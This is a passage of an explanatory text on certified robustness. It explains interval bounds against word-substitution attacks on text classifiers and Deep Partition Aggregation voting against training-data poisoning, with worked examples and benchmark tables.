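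A network represents each word as a list of numbers. Suppose the list has two numbers, a and b. Across the original word and its permitted substitutes, a ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and b from −0.1 to 0.3. If the next layer calculates 2a − b, the result must lie between

2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1.

The same kind of arithmetic gives limits for each layer in turn, up to the final scores. If the correct class's lower limit is above every other class's upper limit, no combination of substitutes can change the label.

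The limits may be wider than necessary. In the example, a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 might belong to different substitutes, so perhaps no actual word gives a result of 0.1. A text that fails the test may therefore still be safe. Jia and colleagues narrowed the limits by training the network to keep its worst possible loss low, and compared the result with a genetic attack that used 60 candidates and 40 generations. These are the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

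| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Accuracy guaranteed by interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each row. For the last network, a perfect search could lower accuracy by at most another 0.8 points. For the network trained with random substitutions, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

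This protection lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. But checking all 1,000 reviews by calculating the bounds took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes, so an attacker who adds words or makes typos may still succeed. It is also harder to obtain in deeper networks, because the limits widen at each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the limits were too loose to use with BERT, although its own method guaranteed correct labels for 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

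### Guarantees against removed training examples

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provide a guarantee against omission attacks. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the training data into k separate parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and use the remainder after division by k.
2. Train one classifier on each part.
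3. Let the classifiers vote on each new case.

Removing or adding an example changes one part of the data, so it can change at most one vote. Altering an example counts as a removal and an addition, so it can change two votes.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a digit, and the smaller digit wins a tie. The digit 3 gets 31 votes, 5 gets 12 and 8 gets 7. Each removal can move at most one vote from 3 to the attacker's target. If the target is 5, the digit 3 still leads by 22 to 21 after nine removals, so the attack needs at least ten. If the target is 8, twelve removals can at best produce a tie at 19 votes each, which 3 wins, so the attack needs at least 13.

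In general, let n_c be the votes for the winning class c, and n_j the votes for another class j. If c wins ties against every other class, the label can't change after

⌊(n_c − max n_j) / 2⌋

removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. If another class would win a tie with c, its count goes up by one in the formula.

The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker chooses the examples, even with full knowledge of the configuration and data. But each classifier's training has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed. Otherwise, removing one example could change the training order for every classifier and affect several votes.

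More parts allow a larger guarantee but leave each classifier with less data:

| Training data | Parts | Accuracy with no attack | Additions or removals withstood by half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

Training all 1,200 MNIST classifiers one after another would take about 6.6 hours on a single GPU, though a developer could train many of them at once.

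For MNIST, the guarantee exceeds Barash and colleagues' square-root budget of about 245 removals, but for CIFAR-10 it falls far short of the corresponding 223. A training set of 400 examples would also be hard to protect against 20 removals. Even a unanimous vote of k classifiers is guaranteed to withstand no more than k/2 removals, so the developer would need to split the set into at least 40 parts of about ten examples each. A vote isn't necessarily easy to overturn with more removals than the guarantee covers, though, since most removals probably won't change even one classifier's answer.

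If the attacker can only change labels, every classifier can safely learn from all the images while using only its own part's labels. With 1,000 parts, this version's predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood 392 changed labels, and its ordinary accuracy was 89.02%. It offers no such guarantee against an attacker who removes images.

Later work has strengthened and extended the voting method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by using each example in several classifiers according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence if each classifier learns as much as possible from its data, but the argument depends on an unproved conjecture. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label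 and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the approach to graphs by dividing their edges or labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead bounds the training process itself, and suggests combining these bounds with voting.
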